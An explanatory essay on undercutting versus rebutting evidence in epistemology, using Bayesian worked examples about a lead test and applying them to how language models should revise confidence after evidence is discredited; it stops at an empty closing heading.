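# Telling suspended judgement from reversed judgement in language models after evidence is undercut

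## What does undercutting evidence do that contrary evidence does not?

Undercutting evidence takes away a reason for believing something without giving a reason to believe the opposite. A driver reads on a news site that a bridge has closed, then learns that the site was showing dummy articles all morning. The bridge may still be closed, but the driver has lost the reason for thinking so. A live picture of cars crossing the bridge would be contrary evidence, because it is direct evidence that the bridge is open.

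The distinction comes from epistemology and also applies to language models. People give these models documents and data to reason from, and some of that material later turns out to be worthless. A model that responds well gives up exactly the confidence it drew from the worthless material.

Most everyday reasoning is open to this kind of loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines reasoning as defeasible when it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so its premises can be true and its conclusion false. Perception is the usual example. Roderick Chisholm argued in the 1950s and 1960s that a person may presume that something is red if it looks red, but that the presumption lapses if the person learns that the surroundings are abnormal, for instance that all the light in the room is red. Philosophers call such information a defeater.

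John Pollock, a philosopher who also built reasoning programs, distinguished two kinds of defeater. Prakken and Horty's *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument* traces the distinction to a paper he published in 1970. A rebutting defeater, or rebutter, is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater, or undercutter, is a reason to doubt that the evidence and the conclusion are connected as they normally are.

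Pollock's favourite illustration keeps Chisholm's red light. In the version in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock 2001), an observer sees an object that looks red, but knows that red lamps are shining on it and that such lamps can make things look red when they are not. The observer can no longer conclude from the object's appearance that it is red. But the lamps give no reason to think it is some other colour, since, as Pollock puts it, "red objects look red in red light too". A red ball and a white ball would both look red under the lamps, so the object's appearance does not help the observer tell whether it is red or white.

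In such a case, the lamps need to be there for a reason unrelated to the object's colour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes a factory visitor who sees red-looking widgets on an assembly line. The superintendent explains that red lights are shining on them to show up hairline cracks. The visitor loses a reason to think the widgets are red but gains no reason to think they aren't. If the superintendent had said instead that the factory uses the lamps to pass off white widgets as red, the remark would also be some evidence that the widgets were white, so it would not be a pure undercutter.

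Undercutting also occurs outside perception. Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, imagines a pollster who surveys 1,000 Texan voters at random, finds that 87% say they will vote Republican, and concludes that roughly 87% of Texans will do so. The pollster then comes to believe that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. (A fair coin would almost never give 87%, but that doesn't affect the point.) The coin-flipping is not evidence either way about how Texas will vote, so it would be a mistake to infer from it that the state will vote Democratic.

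Once an undercutter has removed a belief's support, a reasoner should go back to whatever the remaining reasons support, which need not be ignorance. In *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, Pollock describes a problem he gave to his reasoning program, OSCAR. Fred looks red to an observer, who then hears that she is wearing blue-tinted glasses. Later, Fred looks blue to her. The new appearance would ordinarily be a reason to think that Fred had changed colour, but the information about the glasses undercuts that reason, so the program returns to the conclusion that Fred is red, which the first look supported.

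McGrath (2021) writes in *Undercutting Defeat* that the distinction between rebutting and undercutting evidence is now part of the received wisdom in analytic epistemology, although philosophers still disagree about how undercutting works. His example is a Buzzfeed report that a public official induced a witness to lie under oath. If the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* independently report that the official did no such thing, the reader has a rebutter. If the reader learns that Buzzfeed's reporters relied entirely on one anonymous source with personal interests at stake, the reader has an undercutter. McGrath counts a partial loss of support as defeat, as well as a total loss, and a source with personal interests may still be telling the truth, so a reader might reasonably keep some confidence in the Buzzfeed story. He also allows that a single piece of information can rebut and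 undercut at once.

### A test for lead

Numbers make it easier to see the difference between losing evidence for a claim and gaining evidence against it. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose 30% of water samples from a district contain lead. Someone who knows this, and nothing else about a particular sample from the district, should have a credence of 0.30 that it contains lead. This is their prior, meaning their credence before they get the evidence in question.

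A laboratory now tests the sample with an instrument that reads positive for 90% of samples that contain lead and 10% of those that do not. It reads positive for this sample.

Counting shows what the reading is worth. Of 1,000 such samples, 300 contain lead, and 270 of those test positive. The other 700 are free of lead, but 70 of them test positive anyway. That makes 340 positive readings, of which 270 come from samples with lead, or about 79%. Credence should therefore rise from 0.30 to about 0.79. (It should not rise to 0.90, the accuracy of the instrument, because lead was the less likely possibility to begin with.)

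Odds give the same answer with less work. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so here the prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or 3 to 7. Course notes by Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, state the rule for revising them:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the positive reading it is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds rise ninefold, from 3/7 to 27/7, or about 3.86. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability, and 3.86/4.86 is again 0.79.

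Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a claim are the natural logarithm of its odds. They are zero at a credence of 0.50, negative below it and positive above it. The prior of 0.30 has log-odds of −0.85, and the Bayes factor of 9 has a logarithm of 2.20. Their sum is 1.35, which is the log-odds of 0.79. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician Good calls the logarithm of the Bayes factor the weight of evidence, so initial log-odds plus weight of evidence gives final log-odds. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so the positive reading carries a weight of 2.20 nats. Alan Turing used the Bayes factor in codebreaking in 1941, and Good worked with him at Bletchley.

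Good also explains why the difference between two probabilities is a poor measure of how much a piece of evidence did. Going from 1/2 to 3/4 and going from 3/4 to 1 are both increases of a quarter, but they hardly represent the same amount of support. In odds, the first goes from 1 to 3, while the second goes from 3 to infinity because it ends in certainty.

Log-odds are convenient for questions about undercutting because the test's contribution is a separate term in the sum. Later evidence can remove that term, or leave it in place and add a negative one. Suppose that one of two messages arrives after the positive reading.

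The message "The instrument was printing random readings" is an undercutter. An instrument that prints at random is as likely to show a positive for clean water as for contaminated water, so its reading has no bearing on the sample. The message doesn't suggest that the water is clean, and it doesn't affect what the person already knew about the district, so the belief should return to the level that knowledge alone supports.

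"A second, better laboratory found no lead" is a rebutter. Nobody has found fault with the first instrument, so its positive reading is still some evidence of lead. But the better laboratory's negative result is stronger evidence, provided that the two laboratories do not share some source of error. The person should therefore end up more doubtful about lead than before either test.

If the second laboratory were exactly as reliable as the first, the two results would cancel, and credence would return to 0.30, just as it does after the undercutter, though for a different reason. Orloff and Bloom's notes give an example of near-cancellation in the diagnosis of Marfan syndrome, a disease of connective tissue. In their figures, certain eye problems multiply the odds of the disease by 10, while the absence of a sign in the wrist divides them by 9. A patient with the eye problems but without the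 wrist sign therefore has almost the same odds as before either finding. Both findings are informative, but they point in opposite directions with about equal force. So an experimenter who wants the two kinds of message to produce different numbers needs a rebutter stronger than the original evidence.

The message "The instrument's outputs were the wrong way round" sounds like an undercutter but functions as a rebutter. If the instrument printed "positive" whenever it should have printed "negative", and was otherwise as accurate as before, the positive reading becomes evidence of clean water. Its Bayes factor is now 1/9, and credence should drop to about 0.05. People might casually say that the test was no good whether its result was reliably wrong or simply worthless, but a worthless result should leave credence where it was before the test.

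### Why a yes or no is not enough

Suppose a language model reads about the sample and must answer yes or no when asked whether the sample contains lead, and that it answers yes whenever its credence is above 0.50.

| What the model has read, and what it does with it | Credence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The district's rate only | 0.30 | No |
| The positive reading as well | 0.79 | Yes |
| Then "random readings"; the model drops the test's support | 0.30 | No |
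| Then "random readings"; the model treats the positive as a sign of clean water | 0.05 | No |
| Then, instead, the better laboratory's negative | Below 0.30 | No |

In the last column, the model goes from yes to no in each of the bottom three rows, and "no" is the right answer in all of them. But the model has made a serious error in the fourth row that this column doesn't show. The error matters because at 0.30 it would be sensible to test the water again before anyone drinks it, whereas at 0.05 people might not bother.

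A yes/no answer can also fail to show whether a model responded to the undercutter. If 60% of the district's samples contained lead, the positive reading would raise credence from 0.60 to about 0.93, and the undercutter should bring it back to 0.60. A model that made both updates correctly would answer yes at every stage, but so would a model that ignored the undercutter.

Offering "cannot tell" as a third answer is of limited help, because it can be the proper response both to two pieces of good evidence that conflict and to one piece that has turned out to be worthless. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) describes two equally reliable friends, one of whom says it is raining while the other says it is a fine sunny day. He argues that a rational person with no other evidence believes neither. A credence of 0.30 also may not amount to "cannot tell", since philosophers dispute how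 suspending judgement relates to any particular credence.

When a language model receives undercutting evidence, such as news that a test was worthless, we need numbers to tell whether it drops the confidence the test had given it or adopts the opposite view.

"Confidence" here means a measured probability, either one that the model writes out when asked or one that a researcher computes from the probabilities the model gives to its possible next words. Neither need imply an inner belief. Forecasters can check whether a program's 70% chance of rain was a good figure without supposing that the program has an opinion about the weather. "Withdrawing" confidence and "adopting" a view are likewise shorthand for changes in the measured number. Whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense is a separate dispute, and a researcher can find out whether a model's figure went back to 0.30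 or fell to 0.05 without settling it.

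## Where should confidence settle after evidence is undercut?

Learning that a reading was worthless provides new information, which the updated credence has to take into account. In the lead example, the message "The instrument was printing random readings" had no bearing on the water, so credence returned to the prior of 0.30. Credence should settle somewhere other than the prior when an undercutter also bears on the claim or removes only part of the evidence's support.

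Write H for the claim, E for the evidence and D for the undercutter, and P(H|E) for the probability of H given E. The odds rule extends to two pieces of information with one more factor:

odds of H given E and D = prior odds × Bayes factor of D × Bayes factor of E given D

The last factor is P(E|H,D) divided by P(E|not-H,D), which is the evidence's Bayes factor worked out on the assumption that D holds. In logarithms, the factors become a sum:

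final log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of D + weight of E given D

D undercuts E's support for H when E carries less weight given D than without it. The undercutting is complete when E carries no weight given D, so that P(H|E,D) = P(H|D). The right credence after complete undercutting is therefore the one that D would justify by itself. This equals the prior P(H) only if D has no weight of its own.

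The sum also shows how information can lower credence in a claim without being evidence against it. Someone who hears about the random readings after a positive reading should give up 2.20 nats of support, while someone who hears about them before any test has no support to lose and so no reason to change their mind about the water.

We could measure support by the rise in probability instead of by weight of evidence, but this would change what counts as undercutting. The positive reading takes credence from 0.30 to 0.79, a rise of 0.49. If news about the pipes had already lowered credence to 0.01, the same reading would raise it only to 0.08. By this measure, the news would have undercut the reading, even though the news has nothing to do with the instrument. The reading's weight of evidence, which is the change it makes in log-odds, is 2.20 nats in both cases. The two measures agree on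 when evidence gives no support, so the choice between them matters only for partial undercutting.

Demircioglu (2021), in *On the Very Idea of Undercutting Defeat*, doubts that undercutting defeat is coherent. If the undercutter destroys the support that E gives to H, then E does not support H, and there is nothing to defeat. Nor can E have supported H until the undercutter arrived, because whether E supports H should not depend on what anyone has learned. The formula suggests an answer, that evidence supports a claim relative to background information. The positive reading supports lead relative to what the person first knew, but not relative to that knowledge plus the message about random readings. Both facts hold whether or not anyone has read the message, and reading it changes which one applies to the reader.

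### Three undercutters for the lead test

In the simplest case, the instrument printed every reading at random, with positives half the time. The Bayes factor of a positive is then 0.5/0.5 = 1, and credence returns to 0.30.

Now suppose the message reads "The instrument printed at random for half of that day's samples", and nobody knows which half. A contaminated sample had an even chance of a proper test, which is positive 90% of the time, and an even chance of a random reading, which is positive 50% of the time. Its overall chance of a positive was 0.70. A clean sample's overall chance was 0.30. The Bayes factor is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and multiplying it by the prior odds of 3/7 gives odds of 1, so credence should settle at 0.50.

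A positive reading is itself evidence that this sample was in the half that got random readings. Random readings are positive 50% of the time, whereas a working instrument in this district gives only 34% positives. Seeing a positive therefore raises the chance that the reading was random from 50% to about 60%. Weighting the credences of 0.79 and 0.30 by about 40% and 60% gives 0.50, whereas a simple average would give about 0.55, which is too high.

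If the message had instead read "Half of that day's positive readings were random", 0.55 would have been correct. The kind of fault also matters. If the instrument had been stuck on "positive" for half the samples, instead of giving random results, the right credence would be about 0.43. An experimenter who tells a model only that a test "may have been unreliable" therefore hasn't fixed a correct answer, though any sensible interpretation puts it between 0.30 and 0.79.

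The third undercutter is also evidence against lead. Suppose the laboratory keeps a separate instrument for houses with new plumbing, and the message reads "This sample went through the new-plumbing instrument, which was printing at random." Suppose also that new plumbing is three times as common among the district's clean samples as among its contaminated ones. The reading is now worthless, but the person has learned that the sample came from a house with new plumbing, which has a Bayes factor of 1/3. The odds of lead fall from 3/7 to 1/7, a credence of 0.125.

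A model that went from 0.79 to 0.125 after this message would have dropped well below the prior without making any mistake. Overcorrection means going past the credence that the undercutter alone supports, and here that credence is 0.125. (An experimenter can find out what a model makes of the undercutter alone by showing it the message without the reading.)

This is hybrid defeat, in which one piece of information both undercuts the evidence and counts against the claim. An undercutter can also count in the claim's favour. If the faulty instrument were the one used for houses with old lead pipes, and such houses were nine times as common among contaminated samples as among clean ones, the message would remove 2.20 nats of support and add 2.20 nats of new support. Credence should then stay at 0.79, and a model would be right to leave its confidence unchanged.

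| Message after the positive reading | Weight of the message alone | Weight left in the reading | Correct credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.20 | 0.79 |
| Random for every sample | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Random for half the samples | 0 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Random, and from a house with new plumbing | −1.10 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Random, and from a house with lead pipes | +2.20 | 0 | 0.79 |

### How reliable does a source have to be?

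The first two cases are examples of a general rule. Suppose a source answers yes or no and is right with probability r whichever answer is true. It then says yes with probability r if the claim is true and 1 − r if the claim is false, so a "yes" has a Bayes factor of r/(1 − r) and a weight of log(r/(1 − r)).

*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives the same rule in terms of credences. If p is the credence in the claim before the source answers, the credence after a "yes" should be:

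p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)]

At r = 0.5 the two reliability terms cancel, leaving p. The paper's example is a wall that looks red to someone who then learns that their colour vision is no better than chance. They should return to how confident they were that the wall was red before seeing it, whether that was 0.8 or 0.4. They should not move to 0.5, even though that is the reliability of their vision.

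The table applies the rule to two starting points.

| How often the source is right | Weight of a "yes", in nats | Credence from 0.30 | Credence from 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 30% | −0.85 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| 10% | −2.20 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

If a source is right less than 50% of the time, its report has negative weight, and a source that is right 10% of the time is like the instrument whose outputs were reversed. So for a yes/no question, "that laboratory usually gets it wrong", taken literally, is a rebutter. A model that lowered its credence below the prior after such a message might have interpreted the message literally.

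A person who is unsure how reliable the source is can use their average estimate in the rule, as long as the reliability doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. If the source is equally likely to be 90% or 50% reliable, the average is 70%, which is why the partly random instrument left credence at 0.50.

The rule depends on the source being equally reliable in both directions. An instrument stuck on "negative" would be correct for 70% of this district's samples, because 70% of them are clean, but its readings would be worthless. A report from any source has no weight if it would be equally likely whether the claim were true or false. The neutral point also moves when there are more than two possible answers. Guessing among ten equally likely suspects would be right 10% of the time, so a source that spreads its mistakes evenly over the innocent ones could be wrong more often than not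 and still be good evidence against the person it names.

### When two pieces of evidence overlap

A report can add less evidence than it seemed to even when its source does nothing wrong. Suppose two laboratories each report a positive result for the same water sample. If they ran separate tests of the same quality with independent errors, each result multiplies the odds by nine, and credence reaches about 0.97. The person then learns that the second laboratory ran no test and copied its result from the first.

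This is redundant defeat. The second report loses its weight because it overlaps with the first, but the first test is still good evidence. Credence should therefore fall to 0.79, the right figure after one positive report. A model that went back to 0.30 would be wrongly discounting the first test as well.

Overlap is also a problem for Pollock's definition of a defeater, on which D defeats E as a reason for H if E and D together are not a reason for H. *Defeat Reconsidered* (2013) points out the odd result that, when E and D are each a reason to believe H, D defeats E's support for H exactly when E defeats D's. This is because both depend on whether E and D together are a reason for H.

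But one piece of evidence can make another superfluous without the reverse being true. Suppose a clerk who misreads one printout in twenty phones to report a positive reading, and then the printout arrives. Someone who has only had the call should have confidence of about 0.72, and the printout should raise it to 0.79 by ruling out a misreading. But the call adds nothing about the water for anyone who already has the printout. The weights can represent this asymmetry because the call has zero weight given the printout, while the printout has nonzero weight given the call.

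In bidirectional defeat, two pieces of evidence each support a claim separately but count against it together. For example, suppose a hall light has a switch at each end, wired so that the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Each switch is up 10% of the time, independently of the other, so the light is on 18% of the time. Someone who learns that the near switch is up should raise their credence that the light is on from 0.18 to 0.90. Learning only that the far switch is up would have the same effect. But someone who learns that both are up should be certain that the light is off.

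In this example, the news about the far switch alone supports a credence of 0.90, but the correct credence given both switches is zero. Falling below the credence that D alone supports is an error only if D makes E irrelevant to the claim. Here D reverses E's bearing on the claim, as did the message that the instrument's outputs were the wrong way round. An experimenter can use the credence given D alone as the correct answer only with undercutters that make the original evidence irrelevant.

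### What if the claim has other support?

If three laboratories independently test the sample, each with an instrument as good as the first, and all report lead, credence should be about 0.997. If one of the three instruments turns out to have been printing at random, credence should fall to about 0.97. This drop is less than three percentage points, compared with 49 points when the worthless test was the only one. Both losses equal 2.20 nats in log-odds, but a loss of that size makes little difference to a probability near 1.

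Sturgeon makes a similar point with his pollster, whose respondents answered by flipping coins. Discrediting one reason for a claim does not discredit the other reasons for it, so if she later finds sound polling that also points to 87%, she should believe that about 87% of Texans will vote Republican. She should still deny that her own respondents' answers reflected how Texas would vote.

Language models usually have other evidence for a claim besides the evidence that was undercut. Suppose a model reads in a document that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then learns that a program assembled the document's sentences at random. The model's training still gives it ample reason to believe the claim, so its credence should barely change. A credence that stayed near 100% would therefore not show that the model had ignored the undercutter. If its credence fell to 50%, the model would have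 treated the document as its only evidence.

Each kind of claim can reveal a different error. Confidence should fall a lot when the document is the claim's only support, so these claims expose a model that ignores undercutters. It should hardly fall when the claim has plenty of other support, which makes it possible to detect a model that retreats whenever it is told that a source was bad.

### Must a reasoner know what its view rests on?

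How far confidence in a belief should fall depends on which reasons support it. Philosophers disagree about whether the believer must also have a view about what those reasons are.

Sturgeon thinks so, and his main example is a person who tastes some milk to see whether it has gone off. She believes she is judging by taste but, like most people, she is relying more on smell. She decides the milk is fine. Someone she trusts then tells her that her nose is blocked and that she is having random hallucinations of smell. According to Sturgeon, she can rationally go on believing the milk is fine, because as far as she knows, smell had nothing to do with her belief. If she had realised she was relying on smell, the same news would have undercut it.

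He concludes that an undercutter, unlike a rebutter, works only together with a commitment about where one's view came from. He also accepts that a mistaken commitment is enough. If the taster wrongly thought she was relying on smell, news about her nose would undercut her belief even if she had been relying on taste.

Sturgeon borrows an unpublished thought experiment from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington to show that people routinely keep track of where their views come from. A burglar plans to look at a house and break in only if he sees no alarm. Before looking, he thinks he is much less likely to break in if the house has an alarm than if it doesn't. Once he has looked, he no longer thinks this, because an alarm could only have influenced him through what he saw, and he already knows what he saw. So he has not only formed a new opinion about the alarm but also registered that it came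 from looking. Sturgeon suggests that people do this so automatically that theorists of undercutting have overlooked it.

McGrath accepts part of this. He agrees that when a belief comes straight from experience, as the milk taster's does, only a view about the belief's source can defeat it. But he calls this "higher-order defeat", a third kind alongside rebutting and undercutting, because it works by giving someone reason to think that their belief is unreliably based, whatever its real basis. When a belief is inferred from another belief, he thinks ordinary undercutting works without any view about the source. The pollster infers how Texas will vote from what her respondents told her, and the news about the coins makes that inference a bad one, whether or not she has a view about how she formed her opinion. Even if she wrongly thought that her opinion rested on something else, she would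 still be, in McGrath's phrase, "on the hook" for its actual basis.

Casullo rejects Sturgeon's case altogether in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018). He denies that rebutters and undercutters work in fundamentally different ways, and holds that Sturgeon's account wrongly counts some cases as undercutting and misses others. As McGrath reports the argument, Casullo imagines someone with equally strong reasons for and against a claim. If this person must also believe that the reasons are equally strong before one can defeat the other, then rebutters need higher-order beliefs too. If not, Casullo sees no reason why undercutters should need them.

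McGrath finds it implausible that rebutters depend on beliefs about how strong the evidence is, since young children and animals can presumably have conflicting evidence without such beliefs. He does not think this settles whether undercutters depend on them. His distinction between inference and experience explains why the pollster and milk taster examples both seem convincing.

In tests of language models, the pollster is the closer comparison, because reading a statement about a laboratory result and arriving at a figure for lead resembles inferring from a stated premise. On McGrath's and Casullo's views, the news that the readings were random is enough to require a lower figure. On Sturgeon's view, a lower figure is required only if the model also represents its figure as coming from the reading.

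An experimenter can avoid much of this dispute by choosing a claim about an invented district, so that the model's training supplies nothing specific about it, and by stating which reading the message concerns. The apparent source of the model's confidence is then likely to be the real one. With a familiar claim, the two may differ, because a model might cite the document as its reason when its training would have produced the same figure without it.

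### Where the usual updating rule runs into trouble

The correct credences worked out so far all assume conditionalization, the rule that when a person learns E, their new credence in H should equal their old P(H|E). Conditionalization handles most undercutters easily, but has difficulty with some cases of defeat.

Ordinary conditionalization cannot retract evidence that turns out to be false. Suppose a laboratory assistant tells someone that the instrument read positive, and this person conditionalizes on the statement "The instrument read positive". Their credence in that statement is now 1, and ordinary conditionalization can never lower a credence of 1. If the assistant later admits to having misread the display, the person cannot use the rule to withdraw the statement. Learning instead that the instrument was printing random readings causes no such problem, because it is still true that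 the instrument read positive.

The simplest repair is to conditionalize on something more cautious, such as "The assistant reported a positive reading", which remains true after the admission. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed another, which lets experience make a statement very probable without making it certain. Credence in H is then an average of P(H|positive) and P(H|negative), weighted by how probable each reading now seems. If the assistant's admission leaves the person with no idea what the display showed, their credence in a positive reading returns to 0.34, the proportion of positives in this district. Their credence in lead is then 0.34 × 0.79 + 0.66 × 0.05, which brings it back to 0.30.

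A third repair keeps certainty but lets people conditionalize on statements to which they had given a probability of zero. The usual formula for P(H|E) divides by P(E), so it is undefined when P(E) is zero. Andrey Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability can supply a value, but the person's other credences don't fully determine that value, so they must supply some conditional credences themselves.

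It is harder to say where confidence should settle when the new evidence is that one has reasoned badly. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* describes a cargo pilot bound for Philadelphia whose employer asks whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles instead. Her credence that she does starts at 0.5. She then reads her gauges, which she knows must strongly support one answer or the other, and correctly works out that they support "enough". Ground control then tells her that she has been hypoxic, or short of oxygen, and that hypoxic pilots do no better than chance at interpreting such readings. In fact she is fine, but she has every reason to trust ground control. Many philosophers think that her credence should return to about 0.5.

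*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* explains why conditionalization does not give this result. Before take-off, the pilot would have said that the state of her brain had no bearing on how much fuel a given set of gauge readings indicated. Her old probability of having enough fuel was therefore as high given both the readings and the hypoxia as it was given the readings alone. So if she conditionalizes, what ground control tells her does not lower her confidence.

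One proposed repair is for the pilot to treat her own reasoning as an instrument. She conditionalizes on the gauge readings and also on the fact that she judged them to support "enough". If hypoxia makes that judgement no better than a coin flip, the rule for a source with r = 0.5 returns her to her starting confidence.

The paper concludes that this repair cannot work if the pilot is supposed to be uncertain about what the gauges make it rational to believe. On the standard picture, a rational person's prior already determines what any set of readings supports, so a rational person cannot be uncertain about it. The paper ends by sketching a model that keeps the idea of reasoning as an instrument but drops the idea that the pilot is uncertain about what rationality requires.

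Other philosophers deny that the pilot should lower her credence at all. This dispute affects how a test should be worded. If a model is told "the instrument was faulty" and the experimenter has specified the fault, anyone who accepts the probabilities can calculate the correct answer. There is no agreed answer if the model is told "your reasoning about the reading was faulty", even though this looks like a version of the same undercutter, so marking the model wrong for keeping its figure would mean taking a side.

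## Is returning to the prior the same as suspending judgement?

After evidence is undercut, credence should return to whatever the remaining reasons support. A return to the prior, a credence of 0.50 and suspended judgement can each occur without the others, even though people often call the return "suspending judgement" and treat a credence of 0.50 as the sign of it.

Suppose sound tests have made a chemist 95% confident that a water sample contains lead. A positive reading from another instrument raises her confidence to about 99%, but she then learns that this instrument was printing random readings. She should return to 95%, where she was before that reading. At 95% she has not suspended judgement about the water, and she would still tell people not to drink it. If she did suspend judgement, she would be ignoring the earlier tests. Simion (2024) treats suspending judgement about well-supported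 claims, such as the safety of vaccines, as a typical case of resistance to evidence.

In the district where 30% of samples contain lead, the neutral credence that a sample contains lead is 0.30, not 0.50. You can also tell little from a credence of 0.50 about how much evidence a person has. If half of a district's samples contain lead, someone who knows only that should have a credence of 0.50 that a particular sample does. Someone who has also seen 20 independent and equally reliable tests of that sample, ten positive and ten negative, should have the same credence.

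### What is suspended judgement?

Philosophers traditionally recognise three responses to a claim: believing it, disbelieving it and suspending judgement, but they disagree about what suspending judgement is.

*Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) describes a view on which belief is a credence of 1, disbelief is a credence of 0, and suspended judgement is any precise credence in between. On this view, the chemist at 0.95 and someone who drops to 0.05 because they misread an undercutter are both suspending judgement. The definition is therefore too broad to separate suspension from reversal.

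A narrower version counts only middling credences, say from 0.40 to 0.60, as suspension. This is closer to ordinary usage, but it handles combinations of claims poorly. Someone with no evidence about any of 20 unrelated claims might have a credence of 0.50 in each. Their credence that all 20 are true should then be about one in a million, which the narrower version would not count as suspension. Yet they have looked into the combined claim no more than its parts, so it seems they could suspend judgement about it too.

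The philosopher Jane Friedman has argued that suspending judgement is sometimes permissible even when a person's credence must be 0. If so, the broader definition fails too. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* replies that her argument switches between two notions of rationality and two ways of lacking evidence.

For Friedman, suspending judgement is more than having a particular credence, so a person's credence doesn't settle whether they have suspended judgement. *Suspended judgment* argues that suspension is, or at least involves, an attitude. Merely lacking a belief is not enough, since someone who has never thought about whether a sample contains lead has not suspended judgement about it. In a debate with McGrath, Friedman calls suspension a questioning attitude. It is directed at a question, such as whether the sample contains lead, whereas a belief is directed at a proposition,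 such as "the sample contains lead". Someone with a credence of 0.79 who expects a better laboratory's result tomorrow might reasonably leave the question open until then.

*Friedman on suspended judgment* (2020) questions Friedman's claim that a person suspends judgement about a matter if and only if they are inquiring into it. A person could, for instance, suspend judgement about a sample that somebody poured away years ago, with no hope of finding out. *Suspending is believing* (2021) objects to her general approach, arguing that if suspension were wholly distinct from belief, it would be hard to explain how evidence can make suspension rational or irrational. It instead treats suspension as a kind of belief, which would explain why an agnostic has a neutral opinion rather than no opinion.

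These accounts do not settle how suspension relates to undercutting. Some theories of defeat hold that a person whose evidence for a claim has been wholly defeated should withhold judgement, unless the defeater also supports one side. This is plausible if the person had no other evidence, but the chemist had some.

Constantin (2021), in *Epistemic Defeat*, raises three objections to an account that explains undercutting through suspension. One is that undercutters are sensitive to sources. News about an instrument bears on the claim only through that instrument's reading, while suspending judgement about the claim is a response to everything one knows. Constantin prefers an account in which a defeater prompts a person to re-evaluate the belief.

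Full undercutting can even end in a confident belief. In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann discuss a layperson who learns what an expert thinks. The expert's opinion is a good reason to adopt the same view, and it also suggests that the expert has evaluated the layperson's own evidence better than the layperson could. They conclude that the layperson should stop relying directly on that evidence. The expert's opinion has undercut it completely but has also given the layperson a better reason to hold a view.

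Conversely, a person may have reason to suspend judgement when their evidence is still good. Lord and Sylvan argue in *Suspension, Higher-Order Evidence, and Defeat* that evidence about one's own reliability can be a direct reason to suspend judgement while leaving the original support intact. On this view, the pilot who might be short of oxygen could have reason to suspend judgement about whether she has enough fuel, even though her gauges still indicate that she does.

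Some philosophers represent ignorance with a range of probabilities, known as an imprecise credence. *Defeasible Conditionalization* develops an updating rule that allows a reasoner's prior to be a set of values. Suppose someone has no figures for a district and treats any prior from 0.10 to 0.90 as reasonable. A positive reading multiplies the odds at each end by nine, so the range becomes 0.50 to 0.99. An undercutter should restore the original range. That range is centred on 0.50, but it distinguishes this person from someone who knows that exactly half of the district's samples contain lead and so has a single prior of 0.50.

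A person can suspend judgement without having a wide range of credences, so a wide range is a poor definition of suspension. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a precise credence of 0.50 that it landed heads, and can still suspend judgement about how it landed. Very wide ranges also make it hard to learn from evidence. If a person's range runs from 0 to 1, multiplying all the odds in it by nine gives back the same range, so they learn nothing from the test.

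### How firmly does a model hold a number?

It is hard to test whether a language model can have Friedman's questioning attitude, but easier to test how much evidence it treats its answer as based on, because that amount affects how the answer should change with new evidence.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with coin tosses. Suppose two people start with no view about a coin's bias. One sees one head in two tosses, and the other sees 20 heads in 40. Both should give heads a probability of 0.50 on the next toss. If it lands heads, the first person should move to 0.60 but the second only to 0.51.

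Li and colleagues call the current prediction a belief's content, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. (This is a count of observations, unlike Good's weight of evidence, which is a change in log-odds.) To measure it, they give a model some evidence about a coin, add new tosses, and read off its prediction. They vary the share of heads in the old evidence and in the new tosses to find how strongly the prediction follows each. Then

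weight = number of new tosses × (influence of the old share ÷ influence of the new share)

An ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more should give the old share four times as much influence as the new one. The old belief therefore has a weight of 16 × 4 = 64 tosses.

The researchers tested nine models, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, on 64 tosses presented either as a written-out record or as a summary of the counts. An ideal observer would count either one as 64 observations. But the record counted as between 20 and 53 observations, depending on the model, and the summary as between 9 and 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

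In six of the models, the researchers also picked out records and summaries that had led to almost identical estimates, and added the same 16 tosses to each. In four models, the estimate then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In the fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary, and in the sixth it moved about as far after either.

The results changed when three of the models reasoned in writing before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, and the 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 observations in either form. Li and colleagues propose that the models re-estimate from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count of their evidence. If so, undercutting may be particularly difficult for them to handle, because the discredited evidence usually remains in the text they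 reread.

The study covers only coin tosses, and none of its evidence was discredited. But its method could detect a model's failure to discard discredited evidence, which a single probability would not reveal. Suppose a model is shown 64 tosses, 32 of them heads, and is then told that somebody made them all up. If it started with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, its estimate should be 0.50 both before and after it is told. After 16 genuine tosses, 12 of them heads, its estimate should rise to 0.72 if it has discarded the invented tosses, but only to 0.55 if it is still counting them.

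### Do models use a "cannot tell" option?

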